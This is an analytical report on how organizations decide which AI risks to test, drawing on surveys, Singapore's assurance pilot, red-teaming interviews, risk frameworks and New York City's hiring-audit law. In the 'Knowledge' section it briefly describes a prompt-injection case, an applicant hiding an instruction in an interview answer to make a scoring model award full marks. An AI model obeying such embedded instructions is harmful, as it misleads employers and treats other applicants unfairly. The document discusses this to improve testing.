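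McKinsey's list of fifteen risks doesn't include competitive risk. A company may worry more about a rival automating faster than about any failure of its own system, which gives it a reason to launch sooner and test less. This pressure may influence the testing budget more than any risk on the list, but a survey that lists only the ways AI can go wrong will miss it.

### How far to trust the answers

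Each respondent answers for a whole employer and may not know what its other departments do. In mid-2025, 54% of respondents at all levels said their organizations were working to mitigate inaccuracy. A few months later, 71% of respondents with responsibility for AI or expertise in governing it said the same. Organizations may have improved their practices in between, but the specialists could also have known about work that others hadn't heard of, or have overstated their own work.

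Survey results also depend heavily on definitions. McKinsey's trust survey found that only 8% of organizations had experienced an AI incident, whereas 51% of respondents in its broader survey reported a negative consequence. The trust survey used a formal definition that covers injuries, violations of rights and harm to property, communities or the environment. Responses to the broader survey could include any inaccurate answer that caused trouble, and the term "mitigation" is open to at least as wide a range of interpretations.

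McKinsey also sells advice on managing AI, as does Accenture, where several of Reuel's co-authors work. Such firms benefit if clients believe they are falling behind, which can affect how the firms present results. McKinsey writes that organizations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI reported more mature practices and larger benefits from AI, and concludes that this spending enables "sustained value creation". But companies that spend that much tend to be large. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of organizations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more, while most of those with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Large companies may benefit more from AI for many other reasons.

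These biases probably affect how high the figures are more than how the risks rank. A consultancy that wanted to exaggerate the shortfall would have no obvious reason to make fairness look worse than cybersecurity. Respondents who wanted to impress would, if anything, overstate their work on fairness and the environment, which would make the real differences larger than reported. The ranking is also similar across several surveys, although most come from the same firm and use nearly the same list of risks.

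That list is a more serious problem, because respondents can choose only from the risks on it. McKinsey's fifteen include nothing specific about users who rely too heavily on a system or become attached to it, abusive content, or faulty components from suppliers, all among the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Misinformation has no entry of its own either. Organizations may still care about risks that a survey omits. When Reuel and colleagues offered a category for risks in human interaction, which included overreliance and misuse, 35% of executives chose it, more than chose fairness. None of these lists has an entry for many organizations making the same mistake because they use the same model, so a lender worried about this would have had no option to select.

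## How testing teams decide what to include

Surveys can show that few organizations act on fairness, but they are poor at showing why. A testing team might leave out a risk because its employer has little to lose from it, because nobody on the team thought of it, because the team has no workable way to test for it, or because the team wanted to test for it but was told not to. These four causes (motive, knowledge, method and authority) need different remedies. For example, the threat of a lawsuit gives a lender a motive to test how well its assistant serves dialect speakers, but somebody still has to write test questions in the dialect.

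Testers' own accounts are the best available evidence of which cause is responsible, although they come from small, non-random samples.

### Seventeen systems in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot provides the most direct record of deployers choosing their tests. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing 17 organizations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the testing firm had to test the whole application instead of only the model inside it. Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the pair then tested some of them.

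According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), most deployers were interested in three kinds of risk: inaccurate or unreliable answers, breaches of the rules that apply to the particular use, and harmful content.

| Risk | Systems tested for it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unreliable output | 15 |
| Breach of regulations or compliance rules for the use | 9 |
| Harmful content | 9 |
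| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Weak security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

Some deployers also called a risk a high priority but did not test for it during the pilot. No more than three did this for any one risk, so at most eight of the 17 can have considered bias a high priority. The other nine or more set bias aside before they had to consider whether they had time to test for it. The surveys also suggest that most neglect begins when an organization decides that a risk isn't relevant.

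That decision was probably right in several cases. One of the 17 systems reorganizes old computer code, and it is hard to see how it could treat ethnic groups unequally. The foundation's first piece of advice is to "test what matters", meaning that context should determine which risks a deployer cares about and which it ignores. This is sensible, but the foundation doesn't say who a risk has to matter to, although it mentions "impacted stakeholders" as well as the deployer when describing one way to draw up a list.

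Twelve of the 17 systems served the deployer's own staff, which may explain why some deployers worried less about abusive replies. But a system's mistakes can also harm people who don't use it. Changi General Hospital's application summarizes patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. If it misstates the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, the patient may come back too late. The hospital tested for this kind of error, which counts as "inaccuracy" in the table. Because accuracy tests can protect people who don't use the systems, the low figure for bias somewhat understates how much these deployers did to protect them.

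None of the eight categories covers harm that builds up across many organizations. The pilot also can't show what a typical deployer does. Its participants had agreed to let outsiders test their systems, so they were probably more careful than most. Five of the 17 supplied applications meant for business customers. The organizers did not ask to see any test results.

### Motive

One of those suppliers, the Taiwanese start-up MIND Interview, makes a tool that scores job applicants' answers to an employer's three most important interview questions. Only hiring managers see the scores. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes how a testing firm, Fairly AI, checked the tool for bias. Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them all the same answers, and compared their scores. It also checked whether the interview questions,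 or the tool's written reasons for its scores, touched on the candidate's age.

Both checks were meant to benefit people outside the organization. The bias test followed New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, and the age check followed employment law in the US, the UK and Canada. This fits the argument that organizations test for harm to others when that harm could also have consequences for the organizations themselves.

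The laws seem to have shaped the details of the tests too. Fairly AI compared scores by sex and race, the categories in the New York law, but not by age. A tool can give older people lower scores even if its output never mentions age, and more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday. Because every invented candidate gave the same answers, the test also can't detect whether a tool marks down the phrasing of people who learned the language as adults.

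Customers can also give companies a reason to test. IMDA and the foundation made the pilot a continuing program in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). One later participant, the recruitment software company impress.ai, had its hiring tool tested for bias, among other things. In *Savos Featured in AI Verify Foundation’s Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026), the company writes that business customers increasingly expect this kind of scrutiny before they use AI in important decisions. The claim comes from a supplier's own publicity, but it is plausible because an employer that buys a biased tool may share the blame for it.

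Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work for generative AI. An engineer at an e-commerce company told them that the company put its shareholders first because regulators were unlikely to single it out. The engineer said the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because that was enough to escape regulators' attention and being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

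This is one person's description of one company, but if it is accurate, it suggests that tougher penalties might change less than one would expect. A company that expects regulators to punish only the worst offender has a reason to test slightly more than that offender, however large the fine. Regulators could change this by enforcing a fixed standard, so that a company's risk of a fine no longer depended on how badly its rivals behaved.

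The people in this study are not typical deployers either. Five were university researchers, and most of the others worked for technology companies or for firms that test other companies' systems. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

### Knowledge

MIND Interview's tests also left out security, on the grounds that "the algorithm is used internally and is not externally exposed". But applicants supply every answer the tool scores. One could hide an instruction in an answer telling the model to award full marks, and the employer would then interview the wrong person. Motive is a poor explanation for this omission, because an employer would have every reason to want such a test. More likely, the team considered who would see the scores but forgot that the text comes from applicants.

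Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris, one of the testing firms, said that in the pilot, running tests was easy but knowing which ones to run was hard. The AI Verify Foundation gives three reasons. Published lists of AI risks are long and change quickly, so even experts struggle to tell which risks apply to a given system. Many of the applications do work that nobody had automated before, so there are few past failures to learn from. And because the output is usually free text, people can disagree about whether an answer is a failure.

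Teams could learn about some risks by asking the people affected, but Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely used research on users. When the researchers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, the answers were vague and varied. One person mentioned people who are quick to believe what they read, another teenagers, and a third only the shoppers on the company's own platform. One company recruited users for its red team but chose particularly aggressive ones to act as attackers, which would teach the team much more about people who abuse the system than about people it harms.

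Experts are not always a good substitute for users. A team building a therapy chatbot brought in psychologists to help with design and testing. The questionnaires the psychologists knew from clinical work were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, so the team had to shorten them. In another case, a company surveyed its users and learned that older people who had received one false weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A tester who looked at that alert on its own might rate its severity as low because it caused no immediate harm, even though it could lead someone to ignore a real warning later.

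*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, recommends starting with the harm a system could do where people will use it, rather than with known attacks. The team should then work backward to the ways that harm could come about. This can remove tests from the list as well as add them. For example, a team has little reason to test whether a small model obeys malicious instructions in an obscure encoding if the model can't read that encoding.

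The Microsoft team also poses as ordinary users who mean no harm. In one exercise, its members talked to a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had just lost a relative and someone who intended self-harm. A team looking only for ways an outsider could break into the chatbot would have had no reason to run this test. The Microsoft team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies.

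If a team doesn't know about a harm, making the harm more expensive will help only if the expense prompts somebody to investigate. Teams can learn about such harms more directly from interviews with affected people, complaints from outsiders and advice from specialists. The foundation also suggests watching for when staff ignore or overrule a system's output. This is an easy way to discover mistakes that staff can recognize, such as a wrong date in a medical summary, but a hiring manager who never meets the rejected applicants can't overrule their scores.

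### Method

Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common practical difficulty in the pilot. Thirteen of the 17 participants reported it, while no other difficulty affected more than five. Testers used ready-made benchmarks on only five systems, mostly for risks that are similar everywhere, such as toxic language. They usually had to write or generate their own questions for anything that depended on the deployer's business.

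The risks with ready-made tests are also the easiest to add to a plan. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, IMDA's draft testing guide covered four risks when the pilot ended: made-up answers, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to attack. The draft left out bias, though five of the pilot's systems had been tested for it. A small company that followed the draft step by step could have finished testing without looking for bias or ever deciding to skip it. The 2026 version of the guide does discuss biased decisions.

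Researchers who were not thinking of deployers made some of the choices behind ready-made tests. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts intended to draw harmful replies from a model. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The interviews therefore offer little evidence about how deployers choose tests, but they help explain what deployers find when they look for one to download.

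Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, some because little else was available at the time and others because they wanted results comparable with earlier papers that had used the same data. They mostly kept the original idea of what counts as harmful. One researcher mainly picked prompts about illegal activities over prompts about fake celebrity news, considering them the "most important and most straightforward" kind. One team that built its own dataset to study stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the US.

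Most of the 22 researchers never specified who would be at risk. Nineteen studied only exchanges of one prompt and one reply, which would miss any harm that develops over a long conversation, such as emotional dependence. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. These choices are reasonable for a PhD student who wants to show that a new attack works better than the last one, but they become a problem when a company treats a good score on the dataset as evidence that its chatbot is safe for teenagers.

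Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) similarly argues that people in rich countries have developed most methods for checking AI systems, mainly for each other, so the methods reflect the risks and norms that are more common there. In the pilot, Fourtitude, which provides a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was worried about replies that would offend the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. Its tester wrote some starting prompts with that context in mind and generated attacks from them. A team that cares enough about a risk can test for it without an existing dataset, although the test will be more expensive.

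Harms to other people are often harder to measure, even when the data exist. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft write that security flaws are usually reproducible and their severity is fairly easy to judge, while "responsible AI" harms, such as stereotyping, are "subjective and difficult to measure". One successful break-in proves that a database is vulnerable, but one picture of a male boss with a female secretary doesn't show that an image generator is biased. To test for gender bias, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, ran each one 50 times, and labeled the people in the pictures by hand. Even with 50 pictures, if 40 of the bosses were men, the generator's true share of male bosses could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

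Rare failures need far more tests than the few hundred cases most of the pilot's testers ran. Catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts for each category of risk. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the pilot's testing firms, puts the number at about 10,000 in the foundation's report, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and 300 would give a 3% chance. Running tens of thousands of tests is possible only when a program can judge the answers, so a team has a practical reason to prefer risks that a program can recognize.

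Time was also short. Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and deciding what to test and how took up much of the pilot.

Shared test data would help with most of these problems, especially if publishers state which people and situations each dataset represents. A team may be right that it has no good way to test for a harm to outsiders, but this is partly because nobody had a motive to develop one earlier. For the same reason, a regulator or research funder is more likely than any single company to provide shared data.

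### Authority

Sometimes a team knows about a risk and can test for it, but a manager stops the testing. The clearest example in the interviews by Ren and colleagues involves weather-forecasting software. A red team got the software to produce false reports of disasters, and managers at first thought these might make amusing promotional material. The team then found a way into the system behind the software and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The engineers defending the system could not fix the flaw. According to the tester interviewed, the managers were furious and ordered the team to halt the attacks.

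Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

Neither story fits the simple version of the argument about exposure, in which a company ranks risks by its own expected losses. Weather software that outsiders can switch off endangers the company that sells it, so a company that ranked risks this way would have wanted the test to continue. But the people who stopped it were presumably thinking about their own deadlines and budgets. Fixing a flaw in the basic design would have meant expensive work and a late launch, while the consequences of leaving it alone would have come later and might have fallen on somebody else in the company. Greater liability for the company would not necessarily change such a decision, unless the managers who make it would also bear some of the loss.

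Timing makes this conflict worse. In 11 of the interviews, people described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four mentioned red teaming just before release. By then almost any serious finding is unwelcome. Testers also tend to have little standing in the organization. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

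A manager can also limit a test by deciding in advance what testers may look for. One interviewee worked for a social media platform where a bot writes comments under users' posts. The team received a list of keywords, divided it among four people, and discussed nothing beyond the words on it. An expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. A bot can humiliate a teenager without using any word on such a list. The testers may well have realized this, but their job didn't include looking for harms of that kind.

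Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are still easy to make and managers have less reason to resist them. This advice is mostly for developers, since a deployer that buys a finished product can't go back to the design stage. The deployer could still test the product before signing the contract, while it can still decline to buy. It could also let testers report to somebody who isn't responsible for the launch, and require a manager who stops a test to write down why. A note such as "halted, no budget for a fix" would at least give a later reviewer something to question.

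### The department in charge

Which department oversees AI risks at an organization probably affects which risks it tests. In the AI Index survey for 2025, the most common choice was information security, which was in charge of AI governance at 21% of organizations. Security teams concentrate on harm to the organization, and they tend to sort systems by how easily outsiders can reach them. A hiring tool that only managers use looks fairly safe by that standard. The applicants it scores don't fit easily into a list of threats because they are neither attackers nor part of what the team is defending.

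Microsoft's experience suggests that a security team can expand its testing beyond security. Its AI red team, set up in 2018, grew out of the company's earlier red teaming and still focused on the security of applications in 2021. Since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The security staff worked closely with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to draw up the new categories of harm. The company also paid for software to automate much of the testing.

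A hospital with two people in its security office can't copy all of this, but it can still have one department help define the harms and another test for them. The patient-safety staff could list the mistakes that would hurt patients, and the security office could try to make the AI system commit them. This approach would work less well for harms that no department is responsible for. A lender may have a legal team that handles discrimination claims and a service team that handles wrong answers, but nobody there is responsible for considering applicants whom every lender turns down.

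None of these studies compared the risks that different departments would list for the same system, so the effect of putting security in charge is still a reasonable guess. A company could easily check this by giving its security, legal and customer-service teams the same description of a new chatbot, asking each for its ten most important risks, and seeing how far the lists overlap.

### Working out which cause applies

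The four causes can be hard to tell apart from outside the organization because each leaves the same gap in the test plan. One way to distinguish them is to remove one cause and see whether the organization then runs the test. If the lender received a free set of questions in its customers' dialect and ran them the next week, the obstacle was probably the lack of a method. If it never used them, better datasets alone would not have been enough.

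The Singapore pilot was a rough version of this experiment. Every deployer had a specialist firm to help it test, so lack of skill should have been a much smaller obstacle, yet 12 of the 17 systems were not tested for bias. At least nine of the deployers had not called bias a high priority, so a shortage of test data can't be the main explanation for most of them. Either bias hardly mattered for those systems, or the deployers didn't see how it could matter, or they saw but had little reason to care. The published figures don't show which explanation applies. To find out, the organizers would have had to ask each deployer why it left bias off its list, and ask the people affected by the system whether they agreed.

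## Whether adopting a risk framework changes what is tested

A framework might help deployers that left bias off their lists because nobody thought of it. A team that works through NIST's outcomes has to ask whom a system could harm before it decides what to test. But it is hard to tell from figures on "adoption" how often this happens, because the word can mean at least four things. A letting agency might name NIST's framework as an influence, have a written AI policy, carry out a framework's steps (such as listing the people its model affects), or test for a risk it would otherwise have skipped. Only the last is a change in testing, and nearly all the published figures measure one of the other three.

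### Naming a framework as an influence

The AI Index survey of about 500 organizations asked which rules and standards had influenced their decisions about responsible AI. Stanford HAI reports that 33% named the NIST AI RMF and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001. More organizations named European laws, with 60% naming the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 43% the AI Act. Another 12% said nothing on the list had influenced them. The NIST and ISO documents were new options in the 2025 survey, so their figures can't be compared with earlier years.

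Laws that carry fines therefore had more influence than voluntary documents, as expected from the argument about exposure. But GDPR, which has applied since 2018, also had more time to influence organizations than the two frameworks, which date from 2023.

A company might name NIST's framework as an influence only because its security chief once borrowed a definition from it. In the same survey, 21% of respondents named a US presidential executive order on AI, although the government had revoked the Biden administration's order in early 2025. Some may have meant a later order.

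Estimates of how many large companies have adopted NIST's framework also circulate with no survey behind them and are best ignored. Even real survey results can be misreported. The claim that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025 appears in the AI Index's highlights, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, repeated it as a sign that the profession is maturing. But the chart inside the AI Index shows a rise of three percentage points, from 14% to 17%, in the share of organizations that put such roles in charge of AI governance, and the survey didn't count jobs.

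### Having a policy, and bypassing it

Policies are much more common than either framework. In the AI Index survey, only 11% of organizations said they had no responsible AI policy, down from 24% a year earlier. The accounting firm EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives in September 2026. According to a summary by Neely (2026), *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, 98% of the 202 respondents, all at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, said their company had a formal AI governance policy. EY still concluded that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI.

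Other surveys found far fewer. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports that only 31% of the European organizations surveyed by ISACA, a professional association, had a formal, comprehensive policy. Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) reports that 43% of the more than 1,200 businesses surveyed worldwide by the insurance broker Gallagher had no formal framework for managing AI risks. Company size and the surveys' wording probably explain part of the difference. For example, a one-page rule against pasting customers' data into a public chatbot is a formal policy, but few people would call it comprehensive or a framework for managing risk.

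Such a rule also doesn't have to mention testing, and companies do not always follow their policies. In EY's survey, 47% said their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (also reported in Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). Nearly every company had a policy, so at least two in five must have had one and still bypassed governance. EY warned that "formal governance and operational effectiveness are not the same thing" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*).

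The survey figures don't show whether these companies skipped a risk test, such as one for bias, or only an administrative step, such as a sign-off. In a poll EY (2026) released in March, 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. A policy can't change which risks a team tests if the people who apply it never see the project.

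### Carrying out the steps

Gallagher's survey also found that 44% of businesses had carried out an impact assessment. If the 57% that didn't report lacking a framework all had one, then at least 13% of businesses, or nearly a quarter of those with a framework, had never assessed the impact of their AI. The share could be higher, because some businesses may have done an assessment without having a framework.

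Broader measures of practice are also well below the figures for policies. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries and found that only a third of companies had protocols for every part of EY's own responsible AI framework. In the AI Index survey, organizations averaged 2.3 on a four-point scale where 3 means that all necessary practices are in place. Neither survey assessed organizations against NIST's 72 outcomes. Both also mix testing with other work, so a company could improve its score by training staff or appointing a committee.

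Company boards don't always ask for these steps. The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in early 2026 and found that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for governing AI, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026).

Organizations' opinions of their own readiness are a poor substitute for a record of what they did. In the same survey, Grant Thornton found that 78% of leaders lacked full confidence that their organization could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. But *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 525 US professionals by the audit firm Schellman, 74% believed their organization was ready for an AI audit. Schellman put the share that was actually ready at 27%. "Full confidence" is a stricter test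 than belief, so the two surveys' results may be compatible. Both firms also stand to benefit when clients worry about audits.

EY's September survey comes closer to measuring the effect of examining a system. Among companies that put their AI deployments through a formal assurance review, in which someone checks a system and its controls before vouching for them, 92% found problems. According to Neely, the reviews also changed deployment decisions.

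But the 92% is probably a share of companies, not of reviews, and a company that runs many reviews is likely to find a problem eventually. If each review had only a 10% chance of finding one, a company that ran 24 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The problems could also range from a biased model to a missing form. EY also sells assurance, and *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026), its report on the survey, was co-written by the deputy leader for AI in its assurance business in the Americas.

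### Comparing adopters with everyone else

Several surveys compare organizations that have taken some of these steps with those that haven't. In an EY survey of nearly 1,000 executives, companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than less prepared companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The principles may have helped, but a low count can also result from very little testing, because a company that never looks for bias will have none to report.

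The AI Index survey's results are similarly puzzling. A quarter of respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier, yet only 8% of organizations reported an incident in either year under the survey's strict definition. Respondents may have been thinking of problems too minor to meet that definition, or may have been giving a general impression.

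EY (2026) reported in December that organizations with an "agentic chain of control" were more likely to report greater savings from AI. These organizations can monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them, which at least involves measuring systems in use. But only 6% of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed said their organizations had this control, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), which is about 105 organizations. The comparison was also about financial savings, and an agent can save its owner a lot of money while treating job applicants unfairly.

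None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adopting a framework on which risks an organization tests. Organizations that adopt frameworks tend to differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more money or more cautious managers. If certified companies tested for six of ten plausible risks and uncertified ones tested for four, certification would not explain the difference if the certified companies already tested for six before they were certified.

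An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could recruit 320 organizations about to launch similar systems, such as tools that score job applicants. A panel that included applicants would list the risks that could plausibly harm somebody. Half the organizations, chosen at random, would get help following NIST's framework. The other half would get the same money and the same hours of advice on testing, but no framework, so that a difference in budget couldn't explain the results. After six months, the researchers would count the tests in each organization's records, separating tests for risks to the organization from tests for risks to other people.

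In the Singapore pilot, five of 17 systems, or about 30%, were tested for bias. If adopting a risk framework raised that share to 45%, an experiment with 160 organizations in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more organizations.

A cheaper study could use ISO/IEC 42001 certification, since auditors already see how an organization justifies the controls it includes and leaves out. With their clients' permission, the auditors could compare test plans from before and after certification, and check whether plans changed as much at companies still waiting for an audit.

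### The legal reward for following a framework

Some states have tried to encourage companies to adopt a risk framework by offering a defense in court. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, offers a defense to companies that discover their own violations. A company can qualify by finding the violation through testing, including red teaming. It can also qualify by finding the violation through an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. A company that tests can therefore use the defense without adopting a framework, while one that adopts a framework must still find the violation.

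The defense gives companies a reason to look for faults, but only faults that violate the Act, and few do. The Act prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and worse results for one group are not enough on their own to prove intent. A lender whose assistant accidentally serves dialect speakers badly has probably not violated the Act and would not need the defense. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defense would not help in a private lawsuit under federal law like the one against Workday. Because the Act refers to the latest version of the Profile, a company could also ignore any risk that NIST dropped from it and still comply.

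Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given companies a much stronger reason to adopt a framework. Organizations that used AI in important decisions about jobs, housing or loans would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management program and assess impacts every year. A company that found and fixed a violation could have defended itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

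That law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI sued to block it in April, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced it with a law that starts on January 1, 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments required for the old "safe harbor", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A company that adopted NIST's framework in 2024 so that it could use Colorado's defense now has much less legal use for the framework.

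The start date could still cause trouble. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that Colorado had offered only a statement that its attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Companies will also have 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

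EPIC, a US privacy group, objects that the replacement law removes important safety and testing requirements. Goodwin (2026), however, argues in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* that the new law's scope and liability provisions may still motivate companies to act. Customer complaints are one plausible source of pressure. Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks, for example, will have to disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes. A customer could then discover that the bank had put somebody else's default on their file. But no customer could tell from one file that the model gives a whole group lower scores, so the bank would still need to test the model to find that out.

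### When paperwork counts as compliance

A defense for following a framework also risks letting the organizations a law is meant to control help decide what counts as obeying it, a problem the sociologist Lauren Edelman described long before these laws. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that US civil rights laws banned discrimination at work without making clear what employers had to do about it. Employers responded with visible measures such as written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Managers and lawyers came to regard these as compliance, and eventually many judges did too, often without asking whether the procedures worked. In a 2011 study of federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

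AI frameworks seem open to the same problem. "Substantially complies" is vague, and a policy is much easier to show a court than the absence of harm. NIST's framework allows the letting agency to write that it cannot measure whether its model shuts people out of the whole city, and that statement would be evidence that the agency had followed the framework. However, Edelman's evidence comes from employment law, so the claim that courts will treat AI policies the same way is only a prediction.

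Defenders of frameworks can reply that paperwork often leads to something more useful, and some of Edelman's own research supports them. In a 1999 study, Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal-opportunity offices did not by themselves increase the share of women and minorities in a workforce. But employers with such offices were more likely to set up special recruitment programs, which did increase that share. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly reached a compatible result in 2006 from data on 708 US workplaces over three decades. Women and minorities made broader gains in management after employers made particular people responsible for diversity, through staff, committees or formal plans, than after employers introduced diversity training.

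If AI follows the same pattern, a framework may help most by requiring organizations to put someone in charge. The share of organizations where no department was primarily responsible for AI governance already fell from 9% to 5% in a year, according to the AI Index survey. Someone with that job can ask for a testing budget and has a reason to keep asking. Written records also let the next person build on earlier work, although fear of lawsuits may lead companies to keep those records vague.

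After a few years, it would be fairly easy to check whether the letting agency's paperwork had led to any action. Someone could look up the sentence about the citywide lockout and see whether the agency had since asked its supplier for data from the other agencies, or had copied the same sentence into each year's report.

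## What happens when the law prescribes the tests

A city could avoid relying on the letting agency's paperwork by ordering the agency to run a particular test and publish the result. The agency would then have to test even if it had nothing to gain. But somebody would still have to decide which systems the order covers, which data to use and what to do about a bad result. If the law leaves those decisions to the deployer, the deployer keeps much of its discretion. New York City's law on hiring tools is a practical example.

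### What New York City requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

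Most employers rent these tools from vendors. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that a vendor may arrange an audit but the employer is responsible for it. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor. But the city doesn't approve or assign auditors, so employers and vendors choose their own.

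The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example with 2,584 applicants of known race or ethnicity. These are four of its seven groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
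|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6% divided by 51.7%, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

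US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminating, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold and doesn't require employers to act on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well break others.

### Whom and what the calculation misses

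A tool can have an impact ratio of 1 at the median and still favor one group among the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and these are 70 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 14% and 6% and the ratio is 0.43. Realistic details brought out bias in experiments by Karvonen and Marks, and one of those details was an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the same share as in this example.

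Missing data can matter as much. The city's example mentions another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown but leaves them out of the ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating how much such people could matter by assuming that they all belong to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, and their ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but if 38 of the 250 were Black, matching Black applicants' share of the other applicants, and the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would still fall to 0.77.

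An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American women, who are less than 1% of applicants. Leaving it out is statistically reasonable, because the tool selected seven of these 17 women and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. But the rule means that the smallest groups are the least likely to get a usable result, however many years the audits continue.

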